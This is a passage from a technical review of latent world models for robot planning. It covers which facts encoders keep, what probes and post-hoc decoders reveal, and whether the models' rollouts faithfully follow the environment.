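| Level | What the latent state and an action must suffice to predict | A fact the state can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Observation-predictive | The expected reward and the next observation | How the leaves hang in this frame, if they move at random |
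| Self-predictive | The expected reward and the next latent state | The vase, if it affects neither the reward nor the block |
| Optimal values only | The highest total reward still attainable after that action | When the reward will come |

As an example of the last row, suppose the robot gets one push, and any other action earns nothing. From one starting position, the push earns 0.9 points immediately. From another, the block slides on and the push earns 1 point a step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, both pushes are worth 0.9, so an encoder that only has to support optimal values can give both positions the same latent state. A self-predictive encoder has to give them different latent states because their immediate rewards differ.

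Ni and colleagues proved that an encoder that meets the requirement in one row also meets those in the rows below it, but not necessarily those above. These are minimum requirements, so an encoder may drop any information they don't cover, but it doesn't have to. For example, an encoder that copies the whole history meets all of them.

SPR has no reward head, but it still belongs to the self-predictive level. If the latent state gives the optimal values $Q^*$ and the next latent state $z'$, the reward follows from them:

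$$R(z,a) = Q^*(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(z',a')\big]$$

For the two pushes, this gives the correct immediate rewards, 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Ni and colleagues also place EfficientZero and the original TD-MPC at this level. They list MuZero's level as unknown because MuZero predicts rewards and values but isn't required to predict its next state from its current one. A JEPA without rewards has no guaranteed place in the hierarchy, since a constant encoder can predict its own next state.

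These classifications assume perfect training. To test the levels in practice, Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the measurements that simulated walking and running bodies receive. With more random numbers, agents that predicted observations lost performance much faster than self-predictive ones. But agents that learned only values did worse than both, although they did not have to predict the noise. In 20 grid-world tasks with sparse rewards and clean observations, predicting observations worked best. These tests measured rewards earned, not what the latent states contained, and none used camera images.

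### What each kind of training keeps

The next table applies these results and the earlier experiments to the robot's tabletop, adding a lamp that lights up at random to show which of two spots will earn the reward. Entries marked "proved" follow mathematically for an ideally trained model. Those marked "measured" come from experiments, usually with a simple stand-in for the object. Those marked "conjectured" are only plausible extensions of those results.

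| Fact | Self-prediction with rewards | JEPA without rewards | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the block is (predictable, affects reward) | Keeps what the reward depends on (proved) | Usually keeps it (measured) | Keeps it unless the block is tiny (measured) |
| Which lamp is lit (random, affects reward) | Keeps it (proved and measured) | Drops it unless it helps predict something else (measured) | Keeps it (measured) |
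| Where an untouched vase stands (predictable, no effect on reward) | May drop it (proved) | Keeps it if the place differs between recordings (measured) | Keeps it (measured) |
| Whether the arm has knocked the vase over (predictable, no effect on reward) | May drop it (proved) | Keeps it if the recordings include enough falls (conjectured) | Keeps it, since a fall changes many pixels (conjectured) |
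| How the leaves move (random, no effect on reward) | May drop it (proved) | Drops most of it (measured) | Keeps as much as it has room for (measured) |

The random patch in Pendharkar's small images corresponds to the lamp. In the videos of Sobal and colleagues, the still dot corresponds to the untouched vase and the random dot to the leaves. The reward-free models lost the dot that the actions controlled in those videos, so "usually" in the first row is based on other tests, including the LeWorldModel results below.

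A reward-trained model can leave out background details such as leaves, but it doesn't necessarily do so. *CausalDreamer* (2026) points to benchmarks in which moving backgrounds enter the latent state and interfere with the policy.

### When a JEPA recovers the true variables

A reward-free model can keep everything under certain conditions. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world in which $N$ hidden variables determine each frame. Every variable $s$ follows a standard bell curve, independently of the others, and changes from one frame to the next by the rule

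$$s' = \rho\, s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is the same for all variables. An unknown process turns the variables into an image, possibly in a very tangled way. The encoder outputs $N$ numbers. LeJEPA has no predictor, so it simply minimises the squared distance between the embeddings of the two frames, while SIGReg keeps the embeddings Gaussian.

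Klindt and colleagues proved that if the embeddings are exactly Gaussian, the loss reaches its minimum only when $z = Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder then recovers $s$ up to that rotation or reflection.

The case of a single hidden variable $s$ shows why. If an embedding entry $z$ has variance 1, its loss, the average squared change between frames, is 2 minus twice its correlation between frames. That correlation is $\rho$ for $z = s$, but only $\rho^2$ for the curved function $z = (s^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\rho^3$ for the corresponding cubic. With $\rho = 0.9$, the losses are 0.20, 0.38 and 0.54. Any function of the hidden variables is a mixture of such parts, and every curved part raises the loss.

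A linear probe can then read each hidden variable exactly. Rotations also preserve distances, so a planner that measures the distance to a goal embedding chooses the same actions as one that uses the true variables. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that don't change over time, the Gaussian is the only distribution that guarantees this recovery.

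The robot's table breaks several of these assumptions. The gripper pushes the block, so their positions are not independent. A vase is either standing or lying down, so its state does not follow a bell curve, and it changes far less often than the gripper's position. The theorem also leaves out actions and assumes that the embedding has exactly as many numbers as the world has hidden variables.

If training leaves the loss a small amount $\delta$ above its minimum and the embeddings have the right variances and covariances, the recovery error is at most about $\delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. This bound is $5.6\,\delta$ for $\rho = 0.9$ but $51\,\delta$ for $\rho = 0.99$, so the guarantee is much weaker for frames close together in time.

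Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on images of the two-jointed Reacher arm and reported $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that an estimate explains. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, $R^2$ reached 0.95. When they used recordings of a trained policy moving the arm, the true angles explained at most half of the variance in the embeddings. With successive frames as pairs, a linear probe recovered one joint's angle with an $R^2$ of 0.71 but could not recover the other's at all.

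In another experiment, with eight hidden variables, an encoder with fewer than eight outputs recovered some variables well and the rest poorly, instead of storing a rough version of each. Which variables it keeps is an open question. If a robot's world model behaved the same way, it could keep no information about the vase while tracking the block well.

### What probes find in LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on LeWorldModel's frozen embeddings, a linear one and a small neural network. The table shows the correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values:

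| Task | Quantity | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Block's position | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| Cube | Cube's position | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Cube | Cube's horizontal rotation | 0.062 | 0.164 |
| Cube | Gripper's horizontal rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 |

On Push-T, the embedding contains the block's angle, but a linear probe recovers it less accurately than the position. In the three-dimensional Cube task, both probes recover almost no information about rotation. The images do contain information about the gripper's rotation, because the same probes reached 0.828 and 0.917 on it with the pretrained encoder that DINO-WM uses. With that encoder, the probes also did badly on the cube's rotation (0.176 and 0.304), perhaps partly because a cube with identical faces looks the same after a quarter turn.

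LeWorldModel also reacts weakly to changes in colour. When Maes and colleagues moved objects to random places in the middle of a recording, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments they tested. When they changed an object's colour instead, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

Training a model to predict a missing quantity can restore that quantity to the embedding. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added small networks to LeWorldModel to estimate the arm's joint angles, gripper opening and pose from the embedding, and the change in joint angles from pairs of embeddings. They removed these networks after training. The correlation between probe estimates and the gripper's true rotation rose from at most 0.11 to 0.94 with a linear probe and 0.98 with a neural network. Training the model to predict the action between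 two frames did not have this effect.

A robot's own sensors provide such targets without extra labeling, but they don't record where a vase is. A reconstruction loss would cover the vase, but when Maes and colleagues added one to LeWorldModel, planning success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%.

### Receiving touch and predicting touch

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of targets more closely in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*. They built PokeWorld, a two-dimensional simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object always looks the same, but its mass, drag (how quickly it slows down) and stiffness on contact differ from episode to episode. The simulation can also record the finger's position and velocity and the forces on it.

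Tan and colleagues trained JEPA world models with SIGReg that differed in which of these signals they received and which they had to predict. They then used linear probes to try to read the hidden properties from the predictor's internal state. For comparison, they trained a separate network to estimate the properties directly from the recordings.

| Model receives | Model predicts | Stiffness, $R^2$ | Mass, $R^2$ |
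|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Embeddings | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Images, finger data, touch | Embeddings | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Images | Embeddings, touch | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Images, finger data, touch | Embeddings, finger data, touch | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Separate network trained to estimate the properties | | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Training the model to predict touch made stiffness readable from its learned states, but giving it touch only as an input did not help. Neural-network probes gave nearly the same stiffness results. This is because a model trained on squared error learns to predict averages, so a property lowers the loss only if it changes the average of something the model predicts. Stiffness hardly affects how the object moves, but it strongly affects the peak force on contact. When Tan and colleagues gradually removed the moments of contact from the touch loss, the $R^2$ for stiffness fell from 0.49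 to 0.

A model that reconstructed images without predicting touch still scored −0.01 for stiffness, while one that also predicted touch scored 0.57. These scores come from a single training run per variant.

How far ahead a model predicts also affects what its states keep. An object's velocity has little effect on the next frame but a clear effect on the frame 16 steps later. With a light SIGReg penalty, models that predicted only the next embedding had an $R^2$ of 0.30 for velocity, compared with 0.64 for models that also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead.

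In recordings of real robots, training a network to predict only embeddings also made touch information unreadable to a probe. Before training, a probe could read the force on the robot's wrist from a random network that received force readings, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. After training to predict only embeddings, the score was −0.16. When the network also had to predict force and pose, the score was 0.88.

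### Readable and used are different properties

A planner relies on the model's forecasts, so Tan and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts depended on the hidden properties. They measured how much a forecast changed with a property and divided this by how much the true outcome changed. A ratio of 1 means the forecast changes as much as the true outcome does, and 0 means it doesn't change with the property at all.

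The model in the table's fourth row used drag in its forecasts, but a linear probe recovered drag poorly. During pushes, the probe's $R^2$ for drag was only 0.12. When the object was already gliding freely, the probe still did much worse than the separate network, which estimated drag almost perfectly. Yet the model's forecasts of how far the object would glide depended on drag almost exactly as they should, with a ratio of 1.04, although the predicted distances were generally too short.

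The opposite also occurred. Tan and colleagues trained another version with extra targets designed to make mass, drag and stiffness easy to read, and compared it with a plain version and one that received the true values as input:

| | Plain | Extra targets | True values given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: probe $R^2$ | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass: ratio for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
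| Mass: error in that effect (0 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Drag: probe $R^2$ | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag: ratio after the finger lets go | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Stiffness: probe $R^2$ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness: ratio for push versus retreat | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The extra targets made mass much easier to read, but the forecasts depended on it only slightly more and were no more accurate. For objects already gliding, a probe could read drag well from this version, but the model predicted longer glides for higher drag, when higher drag should shorten them. Stiffness was readable and the forecasts depended on it, probably because peak force was itself a prediction target.

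Part of the problem is how the forecasting network learns. Tan and colleagues froze the version with extra targets and trained new forecasting networks on top of it. Training them to predict the difference that a push makes, instead of future embeddings, cut the error in the predicted effect from 0.34 to 0.19. The same change helped just as much on the plain version, where mass was barely readable.

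These were small models, with about five million weights, in a simple world. But the distinction matters to anyone supervising the robot, because a probe could recover the vase's position correctly while the model's rollouts show the arm passing through the vase.

### What probe accuracy shows

If a probe can predict a quantity from the latent state on new recordings, the state contains information about that quantity, but the information may be indirect. For example, if the block is next to the gripper in almost every recording, a probe can estimate the block's position from the gripper's. That probe will fail when the two are apart.

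A failed probe is harder to interpret. The encoder may have dropped the quantity or stored it in a form too complicated for the probe, or the sensors may never have captured it. The separate network in PokeWorld helps rule out the last possibility, but a world model can score higher than that network. Given only the actions and the object's path extracted from the images, the network scored about 0 for stiffness, while the world model that received images and predicted touch scored 0.43.

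Probe scores can also be a poor guide to planning success. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares LeWorldModel on Push-T with three versions that have additional or different losses. Linear probes recovered the state from all four with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90, but planning success ranged from 49% to 93%. The probes did detect complete failure, since removing SIGReg lowered the $R^2$ to −6.14 and planning success to 2%.

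Training a probe also requires labelled examples of the quantity it should read. To get a warning about the vase, someone has to think of the vase beforehand and collect recordings in which it stands in different places and sometimes falls.

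## Can a decoder added later show what the model imagines?

Unlike a probe, a picture could show the vase even if nobody had thought to ask about it, and researchers can train a decoder for a world model that never had one. They freeze the encoder and the predictor, then train the new network to turn the encoding of each recorded frame back into that frame:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_\phi(\mathrm{enc}(o_t)) - o_t \rVert^2$$

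Training this post-hoc decoder changes only its own weights $\phi$, so it cannot affect what information the model keeps. To look at a plan, researchers run a rollout and decode the predicted states $\hat z$ instead of encodings. This is harder than decoding the training inputs, because a predicted state may be unlike the encoding of any real frame.

Maes and colleagues built a decoder of this kind for LeWorldModel. The decoder has 196 learned queries, one for each 16-by-16-pixel patch of the output. Each query collects information from the model's 192 numbers through several attention layers, and a final layer turns the result into the patch's colours.

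They encoded three real frames, ran the predictor with a given series of actions, and decoded each prediction. On Push-T, the decoded dot and block stayed close to the real ones. On Cube, the decoded images showed the right layout and cube movement, but the gripper's angle was lost in longer rollouts, in line with the probe results. These were a few example rollouts, without error measurements.

### Measuring the pictures

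Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, did measure the error. LePlanner replaces the random search with a network that drafts a plan for a frozen LeWorldModel and corrects it three times. To see what the network was planning, they trained one decoder for Two-Room and one for Push-T, neither of which influences the plans.

A common score for such pictures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

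$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

so 10 decibels more means a tenth of the error. The Two-Room decoder reached 54.8 decibels on new recordings. The score needs a baseline, because most of the scene never changes. A single picture that averages all the frames already scores about 27 decibels in Two-Room, although nobody could find the dot in it. The table compares each decoder with such an average picture:

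| Decoder | Test frames | Squared error (thousandths) | Error of the average picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | From new recordings | 0.006 | 1.93 | 324 |
| Push-T | Held-out frames from the stored data | 0.68 | 4.82 | 7.1 |
| Push-T | 256 fresh frames | 1.28 | 4.73 | 3.7 |

The Push-T decoder's error was nearly twice as high on fresh frames as in an easier test, where held-out frames could come a fraction of a second before or after training frames in the same recording. Bansal and colleagues consider the decoder good enough to locate the block and the dot, but they warn against treating its blur as evidence about the world model.

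An error averaged over all pixels can also hide a missing object. Suppose a 6-by-6-pixel object differs from its background by 0.5 in a 224-by-224-pixel frame. A decoder that left the object out of every picture but got everything else right would still score 37.5 decibels. The error on Two-Room is too small to hide an object of that size.

### Decoding what the model predicts

For each step of a plan, Bansal and colleagues compared the real frame, the picture decoded from that frame's encoding, and the picture decoded from the prediction. They attribute any difference between the first two to the decoder, though the encoder may also have lost information. A difference between the second and third suggests an error in the predictor.

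In the Two-Room example, the first two pictures matched throughout, but the predicted dot got stuck at the wall while the real dot went through the doorway. The paper's main explanation describes the opposite error, in which predictions pass through walls. The episode still counted as a success because the dot finished 15.5 pixels from its target, within the 16-pixel limit. On Push-T, the prediction got worse gradually, and the predicted block stayed close to the real one.

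Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a decoder to find out why a planner failed. They had added a second predictor to LeWorldModel that jumps several steps ahead, so that a high-level search could choose intermediate goals for the ordinary planner. Their decoder trained first on encodings of real frames and then on predictions as well:

$$\lVert D(z) - o \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert D(\hat z) - o \rVert^2$$

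Here $o$ is the frame that followed, $z$ is its encoding, and $\hat z$ is the prediction. The decoder scored 36.9 decibels on encodings and 33.1 on predictions, so its squared error was about 2.4 times as large on predictions.

The second term makes predictions easier to decode, but it can also train the decoder to correct the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor always puts the block a centimetre too far to the left. If predicted states differ enough from encodings, the decoder can learn to draw the block a centimetre further right when it decodes a prediction. The picture would then be correct, but the planner would still compare the uncorrected prediction with the goal. Training the decoder on encodings alone is safer for checking a planner, even if its pictures of predictions look worse.

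In this case the pictures did reveal a fault. The intermediate goals the search chose looked diffuse, with no clear position for the block. With the final goal 50 steps away on Push-T, the system succeeded 38.7% of the time. When Caselli and colleagues replaced the chosen goals with encodings of real future frames, it succeeded 73.3% of the time, so the ordinary planner could follow good intermediate goals. When they instead kept the search close to movements from the training recordings, the decoded goals became sharper and success rose from 38.7% to 48.7%, or to 64.0% when the planner worked through a fixed list of goals.

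The blur probably appeared because the unrestricted search found latent states unlike those of any real frame. That search scored only the last predicted state, which came very close to the goal. Someone who decoded only the end of the plan might not have noticed a problem.

Decoded goals could also show how a model has interpreted an instruction. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a model turns a sentence such as "Close the drawer" into a series of latent goals. Barbeau and colleagues decoded examples from four environments into pictures that show the scene changing step by step from the starting position to the finished task. They published the pictures without scores.

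### Decoders that train with the model

Dreamer's decoder trains with the rest of the model, so its errors change the encoder. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, gave MuZero this kind of decoder in five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a reconstruction loss for the current state and each of the next five predicted states. They gave this loss a weight of 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games, where they also used EfficientZero's consistency loss.

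The pictures were best in Go, where the stones appeared in the right places. In Gomoku, a few blurry stones appeared where the real board had none. In Breakout, the ball was missing, even when the decoder received the encoding of the current frame instead of a prediction. The ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. In all five games, the pictures were worse for positions from early in training, which were unfamiliar to the final model. In these positions, some of the bricks disappeared in Breakout and the ball disappeared in Pong.

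The decoded pictures became blurrier as rollouts got longer. After 20 steps even the Go stones were unclear, and in the Atari games small moving objects blurred most. When Guei and colleagues ran the predictor from the first frame of an Atari game to its end, the pictures no longer followed the real game, though they still did when it predicted only five steps ahead, the length used in training. In the board games, the pictures followed the real game at both lengths, despite some errors.

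They also decoded states inside MuZero's search tree for Gomoku. Legal positions came out clear, but impossible ones, such as those with a stone placed on an occupied point, were blurred. As with the intermediate goals on Push-T, blur was a sign that the search had left familiar states.

The decoder had little effect on how well MuZero played:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
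| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about 62% of games. But when Guei and colleagues trained eight versions for Go with different loss weights, their ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 without a clear pattern, so the differences in the table may be due to chance.

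An object missing from a decoded image may still be represented in the latent state. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball, but the latent state almost certainly contained information about it. The program scored 359 points, about twelve times the human tester's score, and could hardly have done so without that information. The ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction loss.

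The quality of the decoded pictures also changed when the quality of play did not. In Breakout, they were mostly wrong when the reconstruction loss had a weight of 1 or 15, and much better at 25 or 35. These versions scored between 331 and 384, with no trend. So a clear picture may result from a high weight, and it is not evidence that the program plays better.

A jointly trained decoder may also mislead anyone inspecting an existing model that was trained without one. Its pictures show what a model keeps when reconstruction is part of its training, and the same model might keep less without that loss. The loss can affect behaviour too. In LeWorldModel, it lowered planning success on Push-T.

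Guei and colleagues found that EfficientZero's consistency loss made decoded Breakout frames much clearer but had almost no effect in Go. In the images that Ye and colleagues decoded from a model trained without this loss, the predicted states seem to drift. This could be because the predictions lost information, or because they moved away from the states the decoder had learned to decode.

### Missing objects and invented ones

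Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, studied objects that a model should ignore because they don't affect the task. They added a moving dot and a sliding bar to Push-T, and two wobbling grey boxes to a task in which a robot arm lifts an object. They trained their model, LeWAM (not the planner of the same name described earlier), then froze it and trained a decoder.

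In the imagined Push-T frames, the dot and the bar were almost completely missing. The block was in the right place, but its rotation was blurry. In the lifting task, the boxes were missing from some pictures and in the wrong place in others. Hegde and colleagues believe the decoder invented the misplaced boxes. Their linear probes support this, since the probes explained none of the variance in the boxes' positions. The nonlinear decoder also failed to place the boxes.

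A decoder can draw an object without any information about it because of how it trains. With squared error, the best possible decoder outputs an average:

$$D^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,o \mid z\,]$$

The decoder draws the average of all training frames that have the latent state $z$. Suppose the robot's encoder keeps no information about the vase. If the vase stands upright in the same place in 95% of the decoder's training frames and lies on its side in the rest, the average shows an upright vase with a very faint fallen one over it. If it stands in 20 different places equally often, the average shows a vase at 5% strength in each place, which is nearly invisible. The encoder loses the same information in both cases, but the first decoder draws a sharp vase and the second draws almost nothing.

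The next table shows what a person might see after a rollout in which the arm should knock the vase over:

| Predicted latent state | Decoder's training frames | Likely picture |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the vase | Upright in one place in 95% of frames | A sharp, upright vase |
| No information about the vase | Upright in 20 places, equally often | Almost no vase |
| Contains the fall | No falls | Perhaps an upright vase, perhaps a blur |
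| Contains the fall | Many falls | A fallen vase |

The first row is the most dangerous, because the picture gives a person a reason to let the arm move. The same picture could appear in the third row, even though the model has predicted the accident. A very small vase could also be missing from the picture in the last row, like the ball in Breakout.

### Telling the cases apart

The simplest check is to remove the vase and decode the empty table. If a vase still appears, the decoder has added it. The next check compares the encodings of two photographs that differ only in whether the vase is upright or fallen. If they are no further apart than the encodings of two photographs of the same scene, the encoder has lost the difference. If the encodings differ clearly but the decoded pictures do not, the decoder has lost it.

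If the encoder and decoder both pass, someone can let the arm knock over an unbreakable vase, then decode both the prediction and the encoding of the frame that followed. If the vase has fallen only in the picture decoded from the actual frame, the prediction is probably wrong. All of these scenes should come from new recordings, because the Push-T decoder looked nearly twice as accurate on frames from its stored data.

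A person can also edit the latent state directly by subtracting the encoding of the upright vase from that of the fallen one and adding the difference to the encoding of another scene. If the new picture shows the vase fallen over and everything else unchanged, the decoder responds to that part of the latent state, but this doesn't show that the predictor uses the information correctly.

Training several decoders helps if their training data differ. Decoders that start from different random weights but train on the same recordings will tend to draw the same average vase, so their agreement means little. A more informative test is to train a second decoder on recordings in which the vase stands on the other side of the table. If both decoders receive the same latent state and each draws the vase where it stood in that decoder's recordings, the position comes from the decoders.

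Blur in a decoded picture can disappear with more decoder training. Barbeau and colleagues trained a decoder on frozen LeWorldModel embeddings in three environments and followed one held-out frame in each. The decoded picture became steadily more accurate, although the embedding never changed. Maes and colleagues published a similar series in which the pictures sharpen as LeWorldModel itself trains, and they conclude that the embedding captures more and more of the scene. But their decoder seems to have trained over the same period, so part of the improvement may come from the decoder.

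A generative decoder draws several possible pictures for one latent state instead of a single average, as Bordes and colleagues described in 2021. The latent state does not determine the details that change from sample to sample. If a vase is upright in some samples and fallen in others, the viewer knows not to rely on any one picture.

Agreement between samples is weaker evidence, because it can also come from the training frames. If 95% of those frames show an upright vase and the latent state contains nothing about it, the probability that ten samples all show it upright is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If half of the frames show a fallen vase, the probability is about one in a thousand. But to collect a balanced set, someone has to think of the vase in advance, as they would to train a probe.

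## Do the model's predictions follow the world when the task succeeds?

A probe or a decoder can at best show what the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that the arm will clear the vase, even a perfect decoder will show the vase standing when the arm is going to knock it over. Experiments from 2026 show that an agent can succeed without accurate predictions, so a robot that reliably delivers the block may still be predicting badly. PokeWorld had already shown a related problem, that a probe could read a quantity the model's forecasts barely used.

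### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define what it would take for a latent world model to be a good model of its environment. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $f(s,a)$ the true state that follows action $a$, and $r(s)$ the embedding that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathrm{pred}(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)) \ \text{ for all } s, a \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s) \neq r(s') \ \text{ whenever } s \neq s'$$

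The first condition is that predicting the result of an action gives the same embedding as carrying out the action and encoding what follows. The second is that two different states never share an embedding. A model of the robot's table would break the first condition if it predicted that a push moves the block five centimetres when it moves three. It would break the second if it gave a standing vase and a fallen one the same embedding. Taken literally, the second condition also requires the embedding to keep every leaf outside the window, which is undesirable. The condition is reasonable in the paper's own test tasks, where three to six numbers describe the whole state.

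To test the first condition, they ran rollouts with recorded actions and compared the predictions with encodings of what actually happened. They call the resulting score latent rollout consistency, or LRC. For a rollout of $H$ steps in each of $N$ recordings, it amounts to

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert z_{n,H} - \hat z_{n,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert z_{n,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2}$$

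where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoding over all recordings at that step. A perfect model scores 100%. A model that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The score compares embeddings only with other embeddings, so a model whose embeddings leave out most of the scene can still score well. The encoder described earlier, which copies only the unchanging background of each recording, would score 100%. Shrinking all the embeddings doesn't lower the score either, because both sums shrink by the same factor. If every embedding is identical, the score is zero divided by zero. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also trained probes to read the true positions and velocities from the latent states.

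### Three models on three small tasks

The study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on Pendulum (swing a pole upright and balance it), CartPole (do the same by moving a cart) and Reacher (bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). One version of each model learned from camera images and another from the true state, including velocities. Training each combination of model, task and input type with four random seeds produced 72 models. The test recordings were 1,000 episodes per task, each with 100 random actions.

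The table shows the results on CartPole. The velocity error is the error of a probe, as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers:

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
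| LeWorldModel | Images | 96.7% | 10.2% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from images even though their rollouts were poor. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used probes to turn CartPole rollouts back into positions and angles, the predictions of all three image-based models left the true path within 30 steps, which is less than a second of simulated time. Across the three tasks, probes usually read positions with errors of 0 to 7% and velocities with errors of 3 to 22%. A single image doesn't show how fast the pole is moving, so the model has to work out the speed from several frames. Prediction errors were largest during fast motion.

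DreamerV3 trains with a decoder, but learning to reconstruct frames evidently does not ensure that the predictions follow the world. The decoder can draw a frame whether the prediction is right or wrong. MuZero's decoded Atari rollouts also stopped following the game when they ran long enough.

Missing velocities were only part of the problem. Giving the encoders the true velocities at the start of each rollout raised TD-MPC2's ten-step score from 29.6% to 80.8% but lowered DreamerV3's from 63.8% to 37.9%. In another test, LeWorldModel received the true CartPole state scrambled by a reversible function, so the input still contained all the information. It solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three.

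The mismatch between reward and rollout accuracy was clearest in models that received a single image plus the true velocities. TD-MPC2 had an LRC of 5% after 30 steps but earned 865 points, about as many as when it received the true state, while LeWorldModel had an LRC of 94% but earned only 195 points. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, and LeWorldModel has no value head to estimate what happens after its plan ends.

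The claim in the paper's abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment is too strong. With the true state as input, LeWorldModel scored 99.9% after 30 steps of CartPole and earned 757 points. It earned those points with a planner that compared decoded states with the goal, which worked better than LeWorldModel's usual distance between embeddings. The test also favoured LeWorldModel, because half of its training recordings came from the same kind of random actions as the test used, while the other two models learned from their own attempts at the task. But the state-based versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had the same disadvantage and still scored above 95% after ten steps, so the difference in training data does not explain why their rollouts were so much worse with images.

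A low LRC can also come from the encoder alone. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by planning with the true CartPole simulator and adding noise. Noise in the simulated transitions lowered both the reward and the LRC, while probes still decoded the state perfectly. When they added noise only to the encoder, the LRC collapsed but the reward could stay high.

All three tasks are deterministic, have few moving parts and don't involve pushing objects. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, and they don't claim that every latent world model fails this way. In the earlier results, Newt often succeeded with long plans and no new observations, which would be hard to explain if its rollouts were useless. Still, if a model can lose track of a single pole, people need separate evidence before they trust its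 forecast of an arm, a block and a vase.

### How an agent can succeed with a poor model

DreamerV3's policy chooses each action from the current latent state without running a rollout, so errors that build up over a rollout cannot affect that action. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and uses its value head to account for everything later. An LRC measured over 10 or 30 steps therefore tests predictions that TD-MPC2's planner never uses.

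Some tasks also need little planning. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), which introduced TD-MPC, reports that changing the amount of computation spent on planning made relatively little difference on CartPole. The gap between planning and just following the policy tended to be larger for bodies with many joints. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports a similar pattern for MuZero. Search was most useful during training, and only two of the environments tested, Acrobot and 9×9 Go, benefited strongly from search afterwards.

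Frequent replanning can hide a large prediction error. Suppose a model predicts that every push will move a block twice as far as it really does, and the block is 10 centimetres from its target. The planner chooses a push that the model predicts will move the block 10 centimetres, but the block moves only 5. The camera takes a new frame, and the planner chooses another push, which moves the block 2.5 centimetres. After four pushes the block is about 0.6 centimetres from its target, which may count as success, although all four predictions were wrong. Replanning works here because the next push can correct each error, but it can't undo irreversible damage such as a broken vase.

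Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that the explicit model lacks. They did not test this, but *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that it is possible. In a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, an algorithm accurately recovered the transition probabilities from an agent's behaviour, as long as the agent performed fairly well on long-horizon goals. Someone who decoded only an agent's rollouts would miss any such information.

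Prediction training may improve an agent for reasons other than better predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained agents to predict observations that did not match what had happened. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control through text, these agents' predictions were much less accurate, but the agents kept a substantial part of the improvement over untrained agents.

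LeWorldModel has neither a policy nor a value head, so its choices depend on its rollouts. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, worked out how much harm wrong predictions can do in such a planner. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted final distance to the goal under plan $u$, and $D(u)$ the true one. If the two never differ by more than $g$ for any plan the search considers, then the chosen plan $\hat u$ and the truly best plan $u^*$ satisfy

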